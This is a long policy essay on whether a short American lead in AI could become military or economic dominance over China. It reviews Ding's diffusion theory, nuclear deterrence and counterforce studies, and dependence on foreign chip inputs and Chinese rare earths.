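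Kokotajlo's best example against the importance of disease is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He relied on local allies, but no epidemic or civil war helped him. However, he was trying to control trade through a few ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed this plan by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

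The Spanish lead is hard to express in years, because the Americas and Europe had developed separately for thousands of years. Horses, steel armour and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, who had little time to learn how to counter them and none to produce their own. China, by contrast, already has models close to the frontier and knows roughly how American companies build theirs.

Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies to fight alongside him, which makes the conquests an awkward precedent for anyone who thinks a leader can disregard other countries. But he won those allies over after he arrived, by exploiting their grievances, and had never sold them anything. The conquests suggest that a leader may need partners, but they don't show that it needs customers.

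### Ding's account of the industrial revolutions

European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth. Military power can therefore shift before growth rises. Ding studies a slower process, in which one country becomes more productive than its rivals and then uses its wealth to build military and political strength.

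Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving and find uses in most industries. Ding described three stages of technological change to The Wire China. Invention is the original breakthrough, innovation is its first practical use, and diffusion is its spread among users. He argues that diffusion across the whole economy decides which great power gets ahead. According to leading-sector theory, the usual alternative, a country wins by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries.

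| Period | Strong rival | Country that led in productivity | What spread through its economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | France, which made many of the major breakthroughs | Britain | Iron machinery and mechanisation |
| Second, about 1870 to 1914 | Germany, strong in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Third, late 20th century | Japan, strong in consumer electronics and chip components | United States | Computers |

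Diffusion takes so long because users have to reorganise around the technology. Ding's favourite example is the electric factory, which he describes in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. They gained little until they gave every machine its own power source and changed the factory's layout. Ding estimates that the boost to American productivity came four decades after the first dynamo.

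This kind of reorganisation requires many people who understand the technology well enough to adapt it. Ding writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Britain's mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and its workers knew more about machinery on average than workers in rival countries. In the late 19th century, the United States still sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, but it trained mechanical engineers at universities all over the country. A century later it produced many software engineers, with the help of immigration, while Japan concentrated on a few centres of excellence.

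Unlike these successful adopters, the Soviet Union was better at research than at putting new technology into wide use. Ding told Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that it did very well on measures such as research spending and the number of scientists with doctorates. It could also carry out large missions such as launching the Sputnik satellite. But new methods did not spread easily through its planned economy, and it failed to computerise on a large scale.

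Other scholars debated the theory in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The political scientist Daniel Drezner complained that it works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can get some idea by using patents to count how many fields use a technology. That helps with AI, which already has uses in many fields, but a government can't use it to predict which country will adopt AI best. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to specify which kinds of training are effective before looking at who succeeded. Ding conceded that he had not.

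David Kang, another contributor, thought Japan failed to overtake the United States for simpler reasons, including a much smaller population and a reluctance to reform its economy. Ding answered that Japan was a real challenger. In the early 1990s its output per person was about 85 percent of America's and its total output reached 71 percent, compared with around 65 percent for China today. These figures don't explain why Japan stalled, however, and in the interview with Schneider, Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy were among the causes.

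### Adoption at home and sales abroad

Ding applied the theory to AI in the essay that RAND published in September 2025, where he called for a national strategy to spread AI. He contrasted this "diffusion marathon", which he expects to last decades, with a sprint to AGI. Elsewhere, he has proposed training more people to adapt existing models, investing in community colleges and giving small businesses access to computing power.

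The marathon is easy to confuse with the White House's competition for market share because people call both "diffusion". In South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding defines it as the two countries' progress in spreading AI "throughout their respective economies", which mainly means adoption at home. If a Chinese factory uses an American model, Sacks can count the sale as a gain for America, but Ding's measure would count it as wider adoption in China.

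Ding's cases are a warning against relying on exports, because success in a few export industries was not enough to make Japan or Germany the leading economy. Japan won a large share of world markets for consumer electronics and important chip components, yet fell behind the United States in using computers. Political scientists had thought Germany's exports of advanced chemicals made it the main challenger to Britain. The cases don't show that exports did any harm.

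Ding says that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from ideas from abroad, so companies and universities need to stay connected to other countries. But a country can learn from foreigners by buying their products, hiring their engineers and teaching their students, without supplying most of the world's AI.

### Technology that improves itself

The standard reply to Ding is that no earlier technology did research on its successors. Engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, and chip designers have used computers for decades, but people still had to come up with the improvements. If AI takes over that work, the time between generations could become much shorter than it was for steam engines or electricity.

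Ding raised this argument himself in his 2024 interview with The New Bazaar and called it reasonable. He still expected adoption to take decades, because people would have to monitor AI systems, deploy them and reorganise their work. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk defending the view of AI as a normal technology, concedes more. It presents the view as a good guide unless some break, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones.

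Ding already assumes that invention runs well ahead of use, so faster research alone would not refute him. A better objection is that AI might do the work of the engineers who fit a new technology to a particular business. If a shortage of those engineers is what has slowed diffusion in the past, such AI would relieve it. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to do the redesign itself. A country with the best models could then also become the best at using them, and the distinction between a race to invent and a race to adopt would matter much less.

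Ding's history is a better guide to AI in hospitals and steelworks, where permits and machinery would still slow it down, than to AI in software or research. It is also a better guide to AI that needs skilled users than to AI that can replace them.

The lack of a precedent is also a problem for the claim that self-improvement will turn a short lead into dominance. None of these cases tests that claim, because the technologies involved, such as atomic bombs and Cortés's cannons, did not improve themselves. The claim has to rest on evidence about AI research instead.

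### What a handful of cases can establish

A single case can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Mexico shows that a few hundred outsiders could begin the overthrow of an empire of millions, and the years from 1945 to 1949 show that a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world doesn't guarantee control over a rival. But these cases can't show how often a lead brings dominance, because the people citing them picked leads with memorable results.

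Other examples would give a different impression. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had an equivalent in service about three years later. Britain won no decisive victory during its lead, and had given up much of the advantage of its large older fleet. A fair test would need a list of technological leads compiled by someone who didn't know how each one ended.

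Kokotajlo answers the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that three great conquests by people from one small region are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also says he predicted a third before he had heard of Albuquerque. This is good evidence that Spain and Portugal had some real advantage. But the conquerors shared ships, weapons and experience, so the three cases are closer to one example of a lead bringing power than to three independent ones.

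Ding's method is more systematic, since he compares rival explanations across the industrial revolutions and adds statistics on computerisation in many countries. The statistics can test whether a broad base of engineers helps a country adopt computers, but they are much weaker evidence that adoption decides which great power comes out ahead, because there have been so few such contests. Even a theory that was right only half the time would fit three independent cases one time in eight.

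The details of these cases are more useful than a count of successes on each side. The Aztecs, the Incas and Iraq could not copy their opponents' technology in time or threaten their opponents' home countries. The Soviet Union had its own physicists, good spies and a large army within reach of America's allies. China has capable AI labs and nuclear weapons, so the atomic monopoly is the closest of these precedents to an American lead in AI. The comparison would not hold if takeoff were fast enough for the leader to act before China could copy its AI and that AI could overcome China's nuclear forces.

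## Technical studies of military advantage and nuclear deterrence

China has nuclear weapons, so an American lead in AI would bring military dominance over China only if it could overcome them. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. An AI leader with far better tanks, aircraft and drones could win every conventional battle against a country with this capability and still not dare to march on its capital.

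### Why nearly every warhead counts

The political scientist James Fearon explains this logic in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's population, but a country with nuclear weapons doesn't have to. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which size and skill decide the result, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for survival will usually accept more risk than one that merely wants to remove it. By this reasoning, even enormous economic growth from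 AI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear power.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name two conditions under which superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement, and it would have to undermine their nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions hold for the sake of argument.

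*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance a "strategic monopoly". It also describes a lesser "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues adversaries whose nuclear deterrents still work, perhaps by suddenly destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. It is doubtful how far a state could exploit this advantage, because a country that had just lost its power grid and water supply would have good reason to threaten nuclear retaliation.

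A strategic monopoly would be hard to achieve because even a highly effective missile defence would probably let some warheads through. Suppose 200 warheads survive a first strike and the attacker's defence has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, ten would get through. If the interceptions are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is about 1 in 28,500. For even odds of stopping them all, the defence would need a 99.65 percent chance of stopping each warhead.

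Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine could carry all 200. Chinese submarines carry only 12 missiles each, but 12 missiles would also be a strong deterrent.

The attacker's chances improve if it combines a first strike with a missile defence. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an attack destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 30. If the attacker then has a 95 percent chance of stopping each of those, an average of 1.5 get through, and it has about a one in five chance of escaping unharmed. Few governments would take that risk. Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms negotiator, notes that Britain and France never tried to match Russia's arsenal. They built forces just large enough to get past Moscow's missile defences.

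### Fearon on what superintelligence could not do

Fearon objects that if people can credit AI with anything the laws of physics allow, there is no limit to the threats they can imagine and no way to plan for them. He looks instead for problems that even a superintelligence couldn't solve. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, AI can't predict the choice because it lacks the information needed to predict the toss. A missile can also change course at random to make its path unpredictable.

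Fearon's main argument is that a disarming strike would be very complex, requiring thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work together on the first attempt, with no way to rehearse against the real target. If an attack had 1,000 essential steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the attack would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. An attacker could add spare equipment so that single failures mattered less, but spares would not correct a mistake in the plan itself, such as not knowing about a hidden stockpile. AI could run better simulations, but he doubts that anyone could tell whether they were accurate.

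He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He has no answer to that case, though he suspects it would create bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

Fearon's argument is better evidence that an attacker couldn't be confident of success than that no leader would try. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more that both sides might come to fear one in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that such fears, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike.

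### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that better sensors and analysis could find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest of today's nuclear submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean" among their possible superweapons. Gottemoeller argued in 2021, before the current excitement about AI, that sensors everywhere, combined with the analysis of huge amounts of data, were already making such forces vulnerable.

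Submarines are hard to find in the ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for them, but submarines are quiet and the noise of a growing number of ships helps hide them. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect, even from another submarine. AI could combine sonar with magnetic readings of steel hulls and satellite images of faint wakes. But covering the oceans would take an enormous number of underwater drones, many of them in waters the other side patrols. The other side could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

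In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examines quantum sensors, AI, advanced acoustics and space-based sensors. He finds that only the use of AI to process sonar recordings really improves detection, and only incrementally. He concludes that none of these technologies meaningfully threatens today's survivable submarines in the near term.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is much more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites sweeping the oceans. He acknowledges that radar reveals a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, that the lasers need clear weather, and that the satellites would give only temporary positions. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine.

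Much of the disagreement is about whether more satellites can make up for a weak signal. More satellites mean more chances to spot a submarine, but also more false alarms. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. If a sweep produced one false alarm per million square kilometres, the drones would have 360 false contacts to check, and the satellites would have produced more by the time the drones arrived.

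A country could still gain a temporary advantage in tracking submarines. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was fairly good at following Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. The Americans never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, and quieter submarines later made tracking harder.

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. China and Russia put missiles on large trucks and move them between hiding places. Armies already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and AI is good at tasks like picking out a type of truck. Speed matters a great deal because, thirty minutes after a sighting, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 80 square kilometres.

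But the country that owns the trucks has cheap ways to respond. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, mentions decoy vehicles and netting over roads. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's, which weakens the claim that a lead in AI would be enough.

### Missile defence on a large scale

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when, by his account, the defenders stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. At that rate three would still get through, which a country can survive if they carry ordinary explosives, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. Many of Iran's weapons were slow drones, which are much easier to shoot down than an intercontinental missile travelling at 20 times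 the speed of sound.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said an American missile defence system could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are a large part of the problem because they usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them. AI might learn to recognise decoys, but it would need reliable data, and the other side could hide its real decoys or stage misleading tests.

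Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every kind of nuclear attack. Fearon suggests that a country could smuggle small bombs across a border or send them into a harbour by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly, he thinks, because it fears American missile defences. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a more desperate option, in which a weak state threatens to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and risk a nuclear winter. An attacker could not intercept these weapons because they would never be launched.

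### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could try to keep an enemy from ordering the use of its weapons, rather than destroy them. Aschenbrenner's hacking scenario is one version of this, and he speculates about switching off nuclear weapons remotely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could also generate deceptions elaborate enough to hide what a country was doing.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the weapons themselves are simple and not connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders are more exposed. According to Lalwani, American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, from warning satellites to mobile headquarters. She adds that some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit.

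Fearon would keep as many of these systems as possible off networks and protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random and nobody uses one twice, even a superintelligence can't decode the messages without a copy of the table.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Goldstein and Salib think fear of AI could persuade more countries to build such systems, or to let more people order a launch. Either step would make assassination or hacking less useful to an attacker, but would also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

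A cyberattack could still help by causing a delay, which Winter-Levy thinks might give the attacker time to find submarines and launchers. But the attacker can't test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might take an intrusion for the start of a nuclear war.

### Mass-produced drones

Aschenbrenner's most unusual proposal is to send millions or billions of mouse-sized drones into enemy territory to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. Ukraine showed that a simpler version can work in 2025, when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and hit bombers on their airfields, including aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Fearon cites the same attack as evidence that a weaker country can get weapons past a stronger one's defences.

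Parked bombers are much easier targets than missiles in silos with heavy concrete lids. A mouse-sized drone can carry only a tiny battery and very little explosive, and it can't reach a submarine at sea. It might damage a mobile launcher if it found one, but something larger would have to bring it close.

Production would also take time. A country that started with a million drones a year would have to double its output ten times to reach a billion a year. This would take ten months if output doubled every month and ten years if it doubled every year, the two doubling times Davidson uses to illustrate the growth of robots and factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that production could grow quickly enough in the short term, because progress in robotics has been fairly slow.

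Drones would matter more in a conventional war. Fearon says they helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. He guesses that advanced AI would favour defenders once more than one country had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

All these methods would be more threatening if AI made them cheap. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that the necessary technologies already exist but are too expensive or too slow to deploy at the scale required. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten.

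His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other side's spending. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence is hopeless. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

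That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile. If each missile also released ten convincing decoys, the defence would need 11 interceptors to stop it. Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

A tenfold reduction would itself be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of costs and most of the rest is production. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become about 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Some of that saving could come from cheaper supplies. A device that satellites use for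 navigation can sell for over $100,000 even though its parts cost only a few thousand, because the price has to cover research and testing. But welding, fuel and launches would still cost money.

Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles would weaken the moral taboo against a first strike, because they could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. He cites an estimate that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. His argument depends on the attacker knowing where the weapons are and stopping nearly all retaliation. The attacker would gain little from accurate missiles if ten large warheads landed on its own cities.

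His case is strongest as a warning that several partial improvements could add up. An attacker that could find more submarines, delay retaliation and intercept more missiles wouldn't need to do any of these perfectly. But all three would have to work at the same time, and the other side could add warheads during the years the attacker spent building these capabilities.

### Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings

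AI companies have already held real leads in skills that matter to armed forces. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear that Mythos brought a practical gain in finding them. The lead over China was probably real too, since three months later Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still much weaker at hacking than the best American models.

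Disabling a nuclear arsenal is much harder than breaking into ordinary software. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to fully hack a country's missile-warning system, but that flaws of the kind Mythos finds could confuse it or make officials trust it less. That might delay retaliation, but it might also convince a frightened government that an attack had begun.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a method of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The results included a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, but a panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the American standards. The Record reported that in the same week American officials urged a faster move to newer standards because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread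 threat".

A government that secretly broke its rival's encryption could learn a lot about troop movements and perhaps about the location of nuclear forces, but it would have less success with launch orders that used Fearon's printed codes.

In both cases the knowledge went to defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could repair their software, and officials used the encryption findings to speed up the change of standards. Keeping such discoveries secret would preserve their value for an attack but leave the leader's own banks and power stations exposed. Because countries use much of the same software, fixing a flaw at home usually shows a rival what to fix. A lead in hacking can therefore disappear before the rival has equally good AI.

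### How large and how long a lead would have to be

The size of the lead matters because a rival with slightly older AI may still be able to design good countermeasures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a scale of capability on which level 30 might dominate level 15 even though no single step is decisive. A leader would then have to stay many steps ahead while keeping its rival from stealing its models.

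The leader would also have to hold its lead long enough to build and deploy the weapons. A major Pentagon programme takes about 12 years, while most recent comparisons with China put the US lead at four to eight months. To finish within that lead, AI would have to make the whole process 18 to 36 times faster. With a two-year lead, it would have to be six times faster. AI would have to speed up manufacturing and testing as well as design, and do so for several huge projects at once.

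Pimpale's forecast has the same problem, because he assumes that the leader's costs fall while the rival's stay high. A rival eight months behind would have similar AI eight months later, and might cut its own costs before the leader had finished its satellites.

Slow construction can also hurt the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) reports that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. A follower that had caught up in AI might still be years from having safer submarines, so a military advantage could outlast the AI lead that produced it. But decoys, nets and a higher state of alert would be much quicker to arrange.

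A lead of less than a year therefore looks far too short to disarm China unless AI also makes production dozens of times faster or enables an attack that needs little new hardware. At today's production speed, the leader would probably need to stay well ahead for a decade or more. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change her conclusions about deterrence, since countermeasures work only if the other side has time to adopt them.

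A much smaller lead could matter in conflicts that don't threaten a nuclear power's survival. Goldstein and Salib think the loser of an AI race could still protect its own territory but might lose the ability to project force abroad. The leader could win proxy wars. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. That war could be over the factories that supply the leader with its AI chips.

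## Production and trade data: what a leading AI power needs from other countries

Taiwan's chip factories depend on machines, chemicals and minerals from other countries, so several countries besides Taiwan could slow or stop an American AI build-up. The premise about inputs holds only if the leader keeps these suppliers delivering, replaces them, or gets what it wants from its lead before shortages hurt it.

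### One chip from design to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia in California spend about two years designing an AI processor, using software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC then makes it in Taiwan on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan, and project the chip's pattern onto it. They repeat this dozens of times, etching the surface or adding material at each step.

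Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can do this, for around $200 million each. ASML gets the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, which polishes them so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can feed it data fast enough. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, an American company that does much of the work in Asia. TSMC mounts the memory beside the processor in a step called advanced packaging, mostly in Taiwan. Other companies build the finished chips into servers. The data centre then needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a usable level.

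China's main contribution is minerals. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for motors, hard drives and guided weapons. One of them, yttrium, also protects the inside of some chip-making machines. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics. FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at roughly 89 percent.

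| Input | Main suppliers | Approximate share in 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | 100% |
| The most advanced processors | TSMC | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | 80% |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | 90% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan | 50% |
| Refined rare earths | China | 89% |
| Newly refined gallium | China | 98% or more |
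| Large transformers for the American grid | Foreign factories | 80% |

A large market share doesn't always give a supplier much power. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and China dominates production mainly because it sells cheaply. Refineries in other countries could add the equipment to extract it within a few years. ASML's position is much stronger because nobody else has built a commercial EUV machine.

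The Netherlands and Taiwan also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and TSMC's factories use a lot of American equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A Dutch or Taiwanese government that cut off the United States would put its own chip industry at risk. China would have less to lose, since the United States already denies it the best chips and machines.

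Data centres abroad are useful but less essential. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. American companies build abroad partly to get electricity sooner, so losing those sites would slow their growth but leave most of their computing power in place.

### What factories in the United States make

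TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It originally planned to process 20,000 wafers a month there, less than 2 percent of its worldwide capacity in 2024. Because much of TSMC's capacity is for older designs, Arizona's share of the most advanced chips is higher, but Taiwan still makes the great majority of them. The company has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion.

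In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell processors, Nvidia's leading AI chips at the time. The wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor began building a packaging plant in Arizona that month and expected to start production in early 2028.

The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast in 2024 that American factories would have 28 percent of the world's capacity for advanced processors by 2032, up from none in 2022. That would protect the United States against losing chip supplies from Taiwan, but the new factories will still need the same machines and chemicals from the Netherlands and Japan that existing factories use.

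### How long a replacement would take

Sytsma used construction times to estimate how fast a hardware gap closes. He found that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, although the company had built many factories before.

Those figures assume that the builder can buy the machines. Recreating them would take much longer. ASML delivered its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, after years of research, and chipmakers started mass production with EUV only around 2019. Copying an existing technology can be faster. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a working prototype after about six years of effort, but the prototype had not yet made usable chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

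Building a domestic rare earth supply chain also takes years. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* reports that the US Defense Department had spent more than $439 million on one since 2020. The main American producer, MP Materials, was expected to make 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year by the end of 2025, whereas China made 138,000 tonnes in 2018. If American output doubled every year, it would take just over seven years to reach China's 2018 level.

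The table compares these times with takeoffs of different lengths, assuming that the leader starts building when takeoff begins and that AI doesn't speed up the work.

| Replacement | Time at today's pace | Ready within one year? | Within three years? | Within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Chip factory using imported machines | 2.5 to 6.5 years | No | Only the fastest | Yes |
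| Magnet industry on China's 2018 scale | 7 years or more | No | No | Possibly |
| EUV machines | About 10 years or more | No | No | Doubtful |

AI would presumably speed up some of this, but to finish a factory within one year, it would have to make the whole process 2.5 to 6.5 times faster, including permits, concrete and the installation of thousands of machines. The delays can also add up. If AI cut the development of EUV machines to three years and the leader then built a factory in 2.5 years, the first chips would still be more than five years away.

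Starting to build factories before takeoff helps, but little time remains if takeoff is near. A factory begun at the end of 2026 would open between mid-2029 and mid-2033, so only plants already under construction could help in a takeoff before 2029. A leader in a short takeoff would therefore have to rely on its suppliers or on what it already owned. It could realistically replace those suppliers only in a takeoff lasting most of a decade.

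### China's rare-earth controls

The best test of American dependence came on April 4, 2025, when China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, in response to new American tariffs. By June it had approved only about a quarter of the applications, according to CSIS. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car, and parts makers in Europe shut down production lines.

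The United States retaliated on May 28 by telling American companies to stop selling chip-design software to China and announcing that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students. On June 11, the two governments agreed in London on a framework under which China would resume supplies and the United States would keep admitting Chinese students. The United States then lifted its restrictions on design software, and Chinese magnet exports rose more than sevenfold from May to June, according to Caixin Global (2025).

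In mid-July the Trump administration also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful AI chip it had banned three months earlier. The Japan Times (2025) called this a dramatic reversal and noted that looser chip controls had been one of China's biggest requests for years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of the deal over magnets. Rare earths were probably not the only reason, because Nvidia had lobbied for the sales and officials who measure success by market share already favoured them.

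China used its leverage again that autumn. In September the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In October China announced far wider controls of its own, which would have required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission to export products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. Three weeks later, at a summit in South Korea, China agreed to pause the October controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the rule on subsidiaries. The Wire China (2025) concluded that the rare-earth restrictions had forced the United States to back down, and Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had also dropped a threatened 100 percent tariff.

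The two concessions were unequal because the October controls had not yet taken effect, while the April licences stayed in force. The University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), argues that China won tariff relief by pausing a future threat and kept its real leverage. FDD adds that the April system effectively cuts off Western arms makers, which matters to a leading AI power that wants to turn AI into weapons.

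American dependence had barely changed a year later. After another summit in May 2026, the White House no longer claimed that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026). An analyst quoted by S&P Global (2026) said that yttrium made up most of US imports from China of the rare earths in question. In November 2026, China extended the pause on the October controls by only two months, to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also extended a separate suspension covering gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27, 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

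The 2025 shortages hit car factories rather than data centres. They affected AI indirectly, because the United States gave up restrictions on chips and chip software to get magnets for other industries. A rival can therefore use a shortage in one industry to win concessions in another, even if AI developers have everything they need.

The shortages would matter more if a leader tried to mass-produce robots. If each robot needs 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, MP Materials' 1,000 tonnes would be enough for about 330,000 robots a year, and China's 2018 output would have been enough for 46 million. The robot factories in Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's scenarios would need either many Chinese magnets or a motor that works without rare-earth magnets. AI might well design such a motor, but somebody would still have to build the factories to make it.

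Japan's experience suggests that rich countries reduce this kind of dependence slowly. China halted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a maritime dispute, and Japan responded by investing in Australian mines, recycling and substitutes. Over the next decade, its reliance on China for rare earths fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Australia is the main alternative for the United States too, but CSIS says one of the larger Australian projects will supply 4 percent of world demand for two important rare earths, and only from 2032.

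### The Nexperia dispute

A shortage of even very simple chips can stop a factory. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes cheap components that carmakers use by the hundred. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of some of the company's decisions, fearing that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Within days, China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe.

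Honda stopped production in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and German carmakers warned that they would run out too. China began exempting civilian orders after the summit in South Korea. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. But the company remained divided, and a Dutch court kept its Chinese chief executive suspended.

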